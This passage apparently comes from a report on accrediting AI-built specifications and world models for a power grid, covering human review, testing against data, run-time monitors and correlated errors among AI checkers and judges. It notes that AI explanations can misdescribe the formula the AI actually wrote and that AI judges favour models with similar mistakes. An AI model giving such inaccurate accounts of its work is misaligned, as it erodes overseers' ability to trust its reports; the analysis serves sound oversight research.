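Another way to save human effort is to let people find errors and have an AI fix them. Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, using business questions such as how many customers a bank would lose if complaints fell by half. Three AI models translated 405 questions into short specifications with named fields for the goal, the constraints and the part of the data to use.

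Of the 1,215 specifications, 52% were correct. Most of the 578 faulty ones ran without any sign of an error. For example, one question asked for the most important factors behind an outcome, but the specification contained −5 instead of 5, so the chart showed the five least important factors. The chart looked exactly like a correct one, so a reviewer had to read the specification to find the mistake, which was in a single field.

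Gathani and colleagues found that the models were poor at detecting errors in specifications. When asked whether a specification contained a mistake, they were right 64% of the time and too often reported mistakes that weren't there. They were worse at identifying the type of mistake. People therefore identified the type, and the model that had written the specification received instructions and examples for correcting it. The share of correct specifications rose to 80%.

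That is a large improvement, but 238 of the 578 faulty specifications were still wrong. Some repairs also damaged a neighbouring field, for example by moving a condition to a place where it meant something else. A reviewer therefore has to reread the whole specification after each repair.

The people in this study also compared each specification with an agreed written account of what the question meant, which an authority would not have. That account was hard to produce. Two annotators initially disagreed about 179 of the 405 questions (44%), though they settled nearly all of these by discussion. Gathani and colleagues did not test whether ordinary users could find the errors. Their result supports having people say what is wrong and models do the editing, but only when the specification is short enough to read and the people already know the right answer.

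The Safeguarded AI programme is funding tools to scale up such work. According to Ammann, its auditing tools should alert people to edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Related projects are meant to help groups put unstated goals into words, show the source of each change to a model, and warn operators when observations no longer fit the model. HASH, a software company, leads this part of the programme and is also testing the methods in chemical and pharmaceutical supply chains.

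These are the right problems, and the evidence above suggests that tools that find counterexamples will be more useful than tools that display formulas attractively. Ammann wants a few people to be able to direct, check and rely on the work of a far larger group of AI agents. The experiments so far do not show that a small team can do this, even for a game with stationary opponents.

### Explanations written by the AI

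The AI that wrote a specification can also explain it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes prompts that make a model link each part of its formula to the part of the English requirement it came from. It also discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. These links and timelines should speed up review, and a missing link can reveal a requirement that was left out of the formula.

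A reviewer may end up checking the AI's English explanation of a formula instead of the formula itself, and the explanation can look right when the formula is wrong. If the AI misunderstood the requirement, its explanation will probably contain the same misunderstanding. If it understood the requirement but wrote the wrong formula, the explanation may describe the correct formula instead of the one it wrote.

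Several findings suggest that this danger is real. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment preferred English text but judged it no more accurately. In Vinter's studies, specifications in ordinary language encouraged people to reason by habit. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of research on explaining AI systems, in which people performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust. The pathologists who used AIM-NASH, the tool for measuring liver disease, agreed with one another far more once they had all seen its score.

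Readers' approval is weak evidence that a specification is correct. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. Because the students did not have to find any errors, their ratings don't show whether the AI's specifications were just as good or the students couldn't tell the difference.

None of these studies tested how many reviewers notice when a formula is paired with a false AI-written explanation. Such an experiment would be cheap, and an authority that intends to rely on explanations should run it. In the meantime, reviewers could write down what they think a formula permits before they see the explanation. This would help keep them from adopting the AI's reading from the start, and any disagreement would prompt them to look again.

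### How long a full review would take

The grid model may have 50,000 components, but it needs fewer definitions because one definition of a transformer can serve thousands of transformers. In Greenman's 2021 survey, students took a median of 93 minutes to answer 19 short questions, or about five minutes each, including breaks when their browser was idle. If the grid model has 20,000 definitions and each takes five minutes to read, one person could read it in about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year.

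Engineers would need longer, because they have to compare each definition with a manual, a measurement or a colleague's knowledge. If this takes 30 minutes on average and two people do it independently, the review takes 20,000 hours, or about 12 working years. A team of 24 could finish in six months, which is less time than the European Medicines Agency took to qualify AIM-NASH. The review would be expensive, but a country could reasonably pay for it to protect its electricity supply.

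Keeping up with changes is harder. Suppose the AI revises 2% of the definitions every week to account for new equipment and data. Two reviewers per definition would need 400 hours a week in total, which is full-time work for about 13 people. If each change also requires rereading ten other definitions, the authority needs about 140 people. Reviewers will fall behind or start to skim unless the authority limits the number of revisions or requires a proof that a revised definition is equivalent to the old one whenever the revision changes only its form.

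Reading every definition would not find every fault either. Suppose 1 in 100 definitions is wrong, which makes 200 faults. If reviewers misread 15% of definitions, as Greenman's researchers did, and each misreading of a faulty definition lets the fault through, one reviewer will miss 30 faults. Two reviewers whose mistakes are independent will both miss four or five. The true number will be higher because people's mistakes are not independent, as the widespread misreading of "until" shows, and because a reviewer can read a definition correctly and not know that its failure rate is wrong.

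### From the parts to the whole

Each of the 24 reviewers has read only part of the model. The authority therefore knows that somebody has approved each part, but not that the whole model is correct. Even if each of the 20,000 definitions has a 99.99% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is only about 13%. Many of the errors would be harmless, but the approvals do not show which ones.

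Reviewers can check every part of a model correctly and still miss an error in how the parts are combined. For example, suppose six gas-fired power stations each fail on 2% of very cold evenings, and six reviewers check this figure against the records and approve it. If the model treats the failures as independent, the chance of losing all six stations on a very cold evening is 0.02⁶, or about one in 16 billion. But if the stations share a pipeline that freezes on one very cold evening in a thousand, the true chance is at least one in a thousand. The model then understates the risk by a factor of about 16 million, even though all six reviewers were right about the figure they checked.

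Good organisation can reduce this problem. If the definition of each part of the model has to list what that part requires from the others, each power station's definition will include the assumption that gas is available. Software can then collect these assumptions and check whether another part of the model guarantees them. A reviewer who sees the same assumption six times is likely to ask where the gas comes from. But the method works only if the definitions mention gas. An AI that left the pipeline out of the model may also have left out the assumption that gas is available.

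Some evidence also suggests that people read structured specifications better. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) surveyed 25 people with scientific or technical backgrounds about tasks for a robotic arm. They understood specifications more quickly and accurately when these had several levels, with general goals at the top and details below. However, the survey excluded people who did badly on the questions, so the result applies at most to readers who already understand the logic. The result also doesn't show whether readers would notice a connection that a specification's structure leaves out.

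### What "fully audited" could mean

The premise that useful artefacts are beyond human review is too strong as it stands. People can read every line of a model with thousands of definitions if they are paid to and the model does not change too fast. They can read a specification of a few pages many times, and software can help by finding the cases that most need a decision. But the premise is true if reviewing a model means knowing what it permits as a whole and that it omits nothing important. Without help, people are bad at predicting what even short specifications permit, and reading cannot show that a list of dangers is complete.

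Dalrymple and colleagues place a machine-generated model at their third level only after "a full audit by human domain experts". An authority could use this phrase honestly if it said what the experts did. It might certify that two named engineers compared every definition with a stated source, that operators judged several hundred computer-selected cases for the main clauses of the specification, and that someone reread every later change and everything that depended on it. It should also publish the assumptions the experts accepted without evidence.

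The authority should measure how well the reviewers find faults, because their confidence says little about this. It can plant faults in a copy of the model, including omissions such as a deleted pipeline, and count how many the reviewers find. It can also compare two reviewers' lists to estimate how many faults remain. If one reviewer finds 60 real faults, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. Together they have found 80, so about 20 remain. If both tend to overlook the same kinds of fault, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

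Such an audit would justify a claim like "our reviewers found 85% of planted errors and 40% of planted omissions". This claim is much weaker than what most people would take "fully audited" to mean, but an authority can check it. People can only plant omissions that somebody has already thought of, so for other omissions the authority has to look at the grid itself.

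## Testing an AI-built world model against reality

The premise that nobody has an independent standard for testing AI-built artefacts seems weaker for world models than for specifications, because a world model can be checked against new data from the real system. A power grid, for example, produces meter readings and fault records every day. But these records can only expose errors about events that have happened, and a guarantee about forced power cuts depends mostly on very rare events.

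### How AI systems build world models

A language model can read network diagrams, manuals and fault records and write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code with explicit random choices. One line might make the gas pipeline freeze on one very cold evening in a thousand, and another might stop six power stations when the pipeline freezes. An assessor can read both lines, change the figure and run the program again. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for AI agents, points out that people can inspect, replay and verify such a program without the AI that wrote it. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), checked programs stayed exact over 20 simulated steps, while a language model and a small neural network that predicted one step at a time accumulated errors. The method works only where somebody can write down the rules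 by which the world changes.

A learner can instead consider many causal models and assign each one a probability. Suppose it starts with 90% on a model in which two power stations fail independently, each on 2% of very cold evenings, and 10% on a model in which a shared pipeline stops both on 1% of such evenings. Then both stations fail on the same very cold evening. The probability of this is 0.04% under the first model and about 1% under the second, so the learner raises the probability of the pipeline model from 10% to about 74%. An assessor can inspect these probabilities and read the models that account for most of the total.

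For a real grid, nobody can do this calculation exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a neural network to produce models roughly in proportion to their probability, or keeping a large set of candidate programs and reweighting them as data arrive. They think sampling can show how large the network's error is. However, sampling won't reveal a model that the learner can't express. Such a model has a credence of zero, and no amount of data will raise that credence.

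Engineers can also train a neural network as a black-box simulator, which predicts the grid's next state from its recent history and the controller's action. An assessor can examine the training data and run the network on a million situations in an afternoon, but cannot directly see why it makes its predictions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that such networks may lose information about a hazard when they compress their input, and that their output can look realistic despite containing physical errors.

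One model can combine these methods. Engineers understand the physics of lines and transformers, so the AI might write code for those parts and train a neural network to predict household demand. The assessor then at least knows that the neural network needs the most testing.

### Two models that agree about the past

The usual test is to withhold some records while the AI builds the model, then compare the model's predictions with them. The accrediting authority should withhold the records itself, because a developer who can see them can keep adjusting the model until it passes. This test is good at exposing a model that has memorised its training records or that predicts poorly under ordinary conditions.

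Historical records cannot show what would happen if somebody did something new. Suppose a regional grid has 300 large batteries, and in ten years its human operators have never discharged more than a third of them at once. Two models reproduce every record from those years but differ on what would happen if all the batteries discharged together. Model A predicts three times as much support for the grid as a third of them would provide. Model B predicts that the surge would trip the batteries' protective switches and disconnect them all. Another ten years of records would fit both models equally well if the operators kept to their habits.

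The new dispatch controller may not keep to those habits. If its designers optimise it inside model A, it will discharge every battery at once whenever model A predicts that this is the cheapest way to avoid a power cut. In general, optimisation tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. For this reason, Wang, Zhang and colleagues hold that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety.

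AI-written simulators have already made this kind of mistake. Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, gave AI models written descriptions and records of four processes: loan applications, a pharmacy, a factory and a computer cluster. In the loan records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. One AI-written program reproduced every recorded outcome and got a perfect score from the platform that had generated it. But the program ignored the recorded durations and always used one day, so when it was tested on an applicant who finished in one second, its answer was a day late.

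To measure how common such errors are, the researchers put what-if questions to 62 programs written by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which made 7,056 pairs of program and question. They computed the right answers with simulators that they had written separately and checked. They then compared several ways of deciding which of the programs' answers to trust:

| Check | Share of questions answered | Wrong answers accepted |
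|---|---|---|
| The platform's own check | 90.0% | 277 |
| The program reproduces the recorded run exactly | 85.1% | 207 |
| Tests aimed at the change in question | 80.1% | 5 |

The last row is Vouch, the researchers' own tool, which tests relations that must hold in any correct simulator, so it doesn't require the right answer. For the loan program, it adds an hour to another applicant's form. That applicant's results should change, but everything that happened before the extra hour should stay the same. If the program fails this test, Vouch rejects its answers about that kind of change.

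Most of the wrong answers (195 of 277) came from questions about changing the probability that a case takes one route or another. That probability had never varied in the records. In one example, all six programs that a platform had built for the loan process gave the recorded finishing time of 47,253 seconds, but the correct answer was 207,014 seconds.

The results are less alarming than the loan example suggests. One of the three platforms produced 243 of the 277 errors, and the 16 programs from a plain coding agent made none. A program that reproduces history may also be right about new actions, but the authority can't tell from that match alone. Vouch wrongly rejected 430 of 6,075 correct answers. It could write its tests because each process had a complete set of written rules, but the rule that matters for a grid may not appear in any document.

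A change to the rules was harder still. When the researchers added one worker to a team, 47.1% of the programs' answers were wrong. Vouch rejected every answer, including the correct ones, because none of the programs could reproduce the new records. Each new wind farm is a change of this kind for the grid operator.

### Testing where the controller will go

Tests can also miss an important rule because they sample the wrong situations. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied this with a chess-like game on a 25-square board. Under the game's tie-break rule, the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves. This rule decides about 2.5% of games between players who move at random, but about half of games between competent players.

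GPT-5.4-mini received a game's rulebook without the tie-break rule, along with a sample of random games, and wrote a world model of the game as a program. The world model passed if it predicted every move in the sample correctly. Nine of 20 world models passed, each because no game in its sample had depended on the missing rule. A planning program that used these nine scored 34.5% against an opponent that used the real rules, where an equal match would give about 50%. With the full rulebook, all 20 world models passed, and the planning program scored 47.1%.

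If a rule shows up in a fraction r of games, a sample of N independent games misses it with probability (1 − r)^N. For r = 2.5% and N = 40, this is about 36%. A larger sample makes a miss less likely, but it didn't lead the AI to discover the rule in Aguilar Martín's experiments. The AI translated the rules it received and never inferred the missing one from examples, even when they showed its effects. An AI that reads documents about six power stations may likewise leave out a pipeline that none of the documents mentions, even if the fault records hint at it.

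Sampling from the situations that the controller will seek out is a much better test. In another game, which Aguilar Martín designed as an extreme case, a faulty model was correct on all 8,156 checks from random play and then lost every game. Replacing one of 2,000 random games with a game by a competent planner exposed the fault. The grid authority can do the same by running the dispatch controller inside the model, listing the unusual actions it takes, and testing the model on those. The list would soon include the simultaneous discharge of 300 batteries.

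Running properly is weak evidence that a world model is accurate. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), 134 of 135 AI-written game models passed an audit of whether they worked mechanically, yet 107 differed from the reference model of the same game. They more often had extra states and transitions than lacked real ones.

### Experiments, physical laws and established science

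Engineers can choose between model A and model B directly by discharging more batteries. On a mild afternoon with plenty of spare capacity, they could isolate one town and discharge half of its batteries, then two thirds, then all of them. If the switches trip, they have refuted model A. An experiment like this is more useful than decades of passive records because it produces the situation in which the models differ. But nobody will cause a regional collapse to test a model, and a town may not behave like a region.

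Experiments on people are harder to interpret. Suppose the grid model includes simulated households, and the operator wants to know how they would respond to a new tariff. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared language-model simulations of people with real experiments on climate attitudes. Simulations whose answers had realistic averages and spreads were often no better at predicting the effect of an intervention, and choosing prompts to make the answers more realistic could make those predictions worse. Simulated households that behave realistically on an ordinary evening may therefore respond unrealistically to the new tariff.

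A real tariff trial would help only if it was precise enough. If the trial finds that the tariff cuts evening demand by 3%, and the authority accepts any model within four percentage points of that figure, a model in which the tariff has no effect will pass. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) recommends checking for this before running the simulation, using only the trial's estimate, its standard error and the permitted margin. On some published benchmarks, the trial's own figures had already determined that the simulation would pass.

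Testers can check a model against physical laws without any records. The power flowing into a junction must equal the power flowing out, and no battery can deliver more energy than it holds. A tester can check these laws in a million invented situations, including storms worse than any on record. This is particularly useful for a black-box simulator, because nothing in its construction guarantees that energy balances. But these checks can't show whether model A or model B is right, because both obey the laws of physics and they disagree about how somebody set a protective switch, which is a fact about the equipment. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics needs information about the starting conditions, which has to come from observation.

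When the AI has learned a distribution over causal models, the authority can also ask how much credence it gives to models that scientists or engineers already take seriously. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this test but don't say how much credence is enough. For the grid, the guarantee implies an answer. Suppose the engineers have an older model in which the pipeline freezes and the chance of a forced cut is one in a thousand per year. If the AI's distribution gives that model credence c, the overall risk is at least c/1,000 per year. So the AI can claim a risk of one in a million only if it gives the engineers' model a credence of 0.1% or less. If the engineers would give it 5%, the risk is at least 50 in a million, and the authority should ask what evidence the AI has that they lack.

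This test can reveal an overconfident learner, and nobody has to wait for a cold evening to run it. But it compares the AI with human science, so it will not expose a mistake that both have made. An AI that has read the engineers' papers may also give their model a respectable credence without comparing it with the data.

### How long it takes to confirm a small probability

The (1 − ε)^n bound of Dalrymple and colleagues, where ε is the highest chance of a model error at each of n steps, also shows how much testing a guarantee needs. Take steps of an hour instead of five minutes, so that a year has 8,760 of them, and let ε be one in a million. Then

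(1 − 0.000001)^8,760 ≈ 0.9913

This leaves a doubt of about 0.9%, which is nearly 9,000 times the proved risk of one in a million.

Even this ε would be very hard to establish by watching the grid. If N independent hours pass without a model error, the authority can be 95% confident that ε is at most about 3/N. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, because an error rate above the limit would produce a clean record less than one time in 20.) Showing that ε is at most one in a million would take about three million error-free hours, or 342 years. Twenty years of hourly predictions without an error would support only an ε of about 17 in a million, which allows up to a 14% chance of a model error each year.

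To reduce the doubt about the model to one in a million per year, the authority would need about three million years of records. Without a model, the operator would have to watch the controller itself for just as long to establish the same figure. The model therefore saves no time if the authority tests it only as a whole and only by waiting for it to be wrong.

A model saves time when the authority can test its parts separately. A thousand transformers of the same type, observed for 20 years, provide 20,000 transformer-years of evidence about how often that type fails. The model combines such figures into a probability of failure for the whole grid. But failure counts for single parts won't reveal that several parts depend on the same pipeline.

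Butler and Finelli described the same problem for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered software allowed a failure probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it first failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They also considered fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. Using data from six programs, they calculated that just finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Faster computers speed up testing with artificial inputs. They can run a grid model through a thousand simulated winters overnight, but each year provides only one real winter to compare it with.

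Dependence between errors at different hours hardly changes the bound in this case. The bound (1 − ε)^n on the chance of no error is exact if errors are independent, and it also holds if ε limits the chance of an error at each hour given that none has happened yet. If errors depend on one another in some other way, adding up the hourly probabilities still limits the chance of at least one error to nε, which is 0.876% instead of 0.872%.

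Errors that cluster are harder to catch in testing than errors scattered independently. Suppose the model fails only in a type of storm that comes once a century and lasts 24 hours. Averaged over the century, the model is wrong in about 27 hours per million. If those hours were scattered independently, a ten-year record would have only a 9% chance of containing none of them. Because they all come in one storm, the chance is about 90%. A clean record would give the authority 87,600 correct hours but only ten years of evidence about storms.

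The rule of 3/N also assumes that the future resembles the test period. The grid will change, and the people who use it may change too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and then become more aggressive around them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calls independence "only approximate, at best", even for software that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision.

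Finally, someone must be able to tell when the model was wrong. A single outcome refutes a model only if the model ruled it out, so a model that gave a power station a 2% chance of failing may still have been right if the station failed.

### Deliberately pessimistic models

A model can support a sound guarantee without being accurate, provided the outcomes it allows always include what really happens. For example, an accurate model of electricity demand might predict 940 megawatts for a winter evening, give or take 60, while a pessimistic one allows anything up to 1,200. The pessimistic model is nearly useless as a forecast, but a proof that the controller copes with any demand up to 1,200 megawatts covers the actual demand that evening.

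Pessimistic models are also easier to test. The authority doesn't have to estimate how likely each level of demand is, and a single reading of 1,210 megawatts proves the model wrong. A pessimistic model can also resolve the dispute about the batteries by allowing the behaviour in both model A and model B. The proof must then hold in both cases, so a controller that passes will probably never discharge more than a third of the batteries at once unless it can survive losing them all.

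That caution is expensive and sometimes reduces safety. Covering an extra 200 megawatts all year, at an assumed £10 per megawatt of reserve per hour, costs about £17.5m. In an emergency, the controller does without two thirds of its batteries, which might have worked. Pessimistic assumptions add up, too. If 20 towns can each reach their highest possible demand, the model must allow for all of them doing so in the same minute, even though that may never happen. Experiments are therefore also useful because each one that rules out a bad possibility lets the operator reduce the cost of caution.

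An assumption that is cautious about one danger can be optimistic about another. Overestimating demand is cautious if the danger is an overloaded line. But on a sunny Sunday in May, the danger may be too little demand to absorb the solar power, and a model that always assumes high demand will miss it. A pessimistic model therefore has to allow the whole range of possible values, and its author has to know which quantities need a range. The extra states in AI-written game models are no substitute for that knowledge, because a model can allow many states that never occur and still omit one that does, such as the frozen pipeline.

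### Monitoring the model in operation

The authority can keep testing the model after accrediting it, using a run-time monitor that compares each new observation with what the model allows. If an observation doesn't fit, a backup controller takes over. The backup is needed because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, an operator can't just switch off a safety-critical controller, any more than a driver can switch off the steering of a moving car.

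Monitoring works best against slow changes. If households install heat pumps and winter demand rises by 2% a year, the monitor will show the readings approaching the model's limit long before they cross it. It also catches faulty meters, equipment that heats up faster than its manual specifies, and weather outside the approved range.

Monitoring is much less useful when the first sign of an error is the accident. If model B is right about the batteries, everything will look normal until the controller discharges them all, and the monitor will detect the problem only after they have disconnected. An overloaded grid can lose line after line within seconds, while the controller acts only every five minutes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem with a robot whose model has lost track of a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the robot sets off, and by the time its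 sensors correct the mistake, it may not be able to stop. The backup must therefore be able to recover from any state the main controller can reach before the alarm. Engineers also need a model to prove that it can, and they have to prove it.

Monitors also make errors. At 105,120 steps a year, a monitor that raises a false alarm once every 10,000 steps would transfer control about ten times a year, and each transfer carries some risk. A looser monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real errors. The records may not show which kind of error a monitor is making, because an intervention changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad note that when a monitor makes a self-driving car brake, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually with a simulator, so their assessment of a monitor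 meant to check a model itself depends on a model. Salako and Muhammad also show that logs which record failures without distinguishing false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to interpret them cautiously.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and checking it again before each renewal. If ε is one in a million per hour, the doubt over one week is 0.017%, but over 52 weeks it adds up to 0.9% unless the weekly checks find errors that would otherwise have persisted.

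### Whether the world is too complex to model

Some critics think this effort is misplaced because no model of the relevant parts of the world could be good enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that its onboard software was free of certain faults, but nobody proved that the rover would land. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

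Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed that an AI system could verify that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use was below some limit. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body of roughly 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, the most advanced simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Even with a perfect simulator, nobody could measure a body in enough detail to set the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* and likens what the proposal requires to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

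A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the proposals include much narrower tasks. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will refuse to make certain listed pathogens requires a model of the machine and the list, but no model of a human body. Steve Omohundro, co-author of another proposal that Dickson criticises, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design systems whose safety they can prove. Another commenter, who strongly favours software that carries its own proofs, still found the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

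Omohundro's point is useful for the grid. If nobody knows what happens when all 300 batteries discharge together, engineers can install a limiter that physically prevents it. The model then only needs to describe the limiter correctly. Engineers can't prevent ice storms this way, but limiters can remove many of the hardest questions about new actions.

Dalrymple and colleagues' general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. This is true but does not fully answer Dickson, because some methods rely on fewer assumptions than others, or on ones that are easier to test. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line, for example, relies on far fewer assumptions than a proof about the whole region. Dickson accepts that formal methods might give guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods, which is not very different from a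 guarantee relative to a model that includes its own uncertainty. The remaining dispute is over how small a risk anyone can honestly promise, which depends on the application. Grid physics is far better understood than virology, but demand, weather and shared causes of failure are not.

An authority can therefore test a world model against evidence that does not depend on the AI. Meter readings, experiments, physical laws and older engineering models can all refute a bad grid model. But they cannot confirm a model to a one-in-a-million standard, because the events that matter are too rare and the grid changes too quickly. To rely on such tests, an authority has to accept a much larger figure, or restrict the controller to actions that people have already tried and make pessimistic assumptions about the rest. A one-in-a-million claim would still depend on the model's structure being right,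 including for combinations of events that nobody has seen.

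## Cross-checking by independently trained models

Human experts would need about 20,000 hours to check every definition in the grid model twice. A second AI system could do it far faster and more cheaply. The operator could also have AI systems from three companies write the model separately, and ask its experts to check only where the results differ. Both plans rely on one system catching another's errors. According to the second premise of the case against accreditation, they fail because AI reviewers share the author's errors.

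Researchers have found that AI systems share errors more often than chance would predict, but don't share all of them. A second system's approval therefore adds some assurance, but three or four approvals provide less than the near-guarantee they would give if systems shared errors only by chance.

### Separate training and independent failure

Models trained by two companies that share no data, code or staff can still fail on the same questions. Their failures are independent only if one model getting a question wrong doesn't change the probability that the other does too. Separate training doesn't ensure this, because some questions are harder than others.

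Suppose 2% of the definitions in the grid model are tricky, and each of two checkers misjudges a random half of the tricky ones and none of the rest. Each checker then has an error rate of 1%. Both misjudge a quarter of the tricky definitions, or 0.5% of the total, which is fifty times the 0.01% predicted by multiplying their error rates. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) describes Eckhardt and Lee's general model of this effect for computer programs.

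The rate at which two checkers both accept a false claim depends on three numbers. Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities that each checker accepts a false claim, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and positive if they tend to occur together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

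p1·p2 + ρ√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

The term before the plus sign is the overlap expected by chance, and the term after it is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. At a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%. The figure can't exceed 5%, because the two can't jointly accept more false claims than the better one accepts alone. If the grid model has 200 faulty definitions, the pair would miss about 1, 5 or 10 of them depending on the correlation, and an authority couldn't tell which from the two error rates alone.

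Correlation matters more as checkers improve. If both have the same small error rate p, the formula gives roughly ρp. Two independent checkers that each miss one fault in a thousand would together miss one in a million. At a correlation of 0.3 they miss about one in 3,300, so the second checker catches only 70% of what the first one missed. A tiny probability therefore can't be reached by simply multiplying several moderate ones. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low probabilities, and that no other argument for independence is strong enough to replace experiments.

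### Programs written separately by people and by AI

Software engineers have relied on cross-checking for decades. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Some systems run two versions and stop if the results differ. Swedish railways, for example, turned their signals red when two control programs gave different results.

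*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass an entry test of 200 cases before the researchers ran it on a million more. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code on their own. It used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. The expected figure for 1986 below comes from a post on a software-engineering blog, *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026).

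| | 1986 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27, by students | 48, by AI agents |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

Some of the students had the same gaps in their geometry, though they had not copied from one another. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

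Many of the AI agents made the same mistake when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle a much smaller circle will contain them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in the work of several competing companies' agents. Other shared failures came from an ambiguous rule about comparing angles, which was still in Knight and Leveson's specification forty years later. Knight and Leveson had believed that the specification caused none of the shared faults they examined, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

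Voting still reduced failures. A single AI-written program failed 387 times in a million on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, but 10,296 of those contained at least two programs that never failed on their own, so the vote could not go wrong. Among the other 7,000 groups, which had two or three faulty programs, 1,548 (22%) avoided every failure. Voting did nothing against a mistake that two members shared, and was best at removing unusual faults. One very bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures by single programs, yet no group of three failed more than 419 times.

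A larger study the following month, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a similar partial benefit when 12 models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. Groups of three models achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all three programs came from the same model, they achieved only 27%. Using different models therefore helped, but no combination beat the best single model.

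Asking a model for an unconventional solution hardly changed which tests its programs failed. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, which are the closest these problems come to a winter storm on the power grid. Programs that failed in different ways often had the same underlying fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 patterns of failure, mostly because they relied on totals, such as the dimensions of the grid in the problem, and ignored how its contents were arranged. The problems were short and clearly specified, which Nogueira and colleagues consider the conditions most favorable to independence.

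### Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

Reviewers mostly judge things that others have written, and models tend to make the same mistakes in this task too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choices. Errors matched more often between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

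*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. When models judged one another's answers, they gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even when the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, though the Llama model was the more accurate of the two.

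Better models can have more correlated errors without sharing more errors in total. If two checkers each miss 1% of faults, at most 1% of faults will escape both, however alike the checkers are. The trend may also be weaker than it looks, because when an answer key is wrong, two good models may both give the right answer and be counted as sharing an error. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, apparently because weak models all made the same simple mistakes.

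Adding more judges quickly stops helping when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k votes with average correlation ρ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, which gives 2.2 for this panel. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure.

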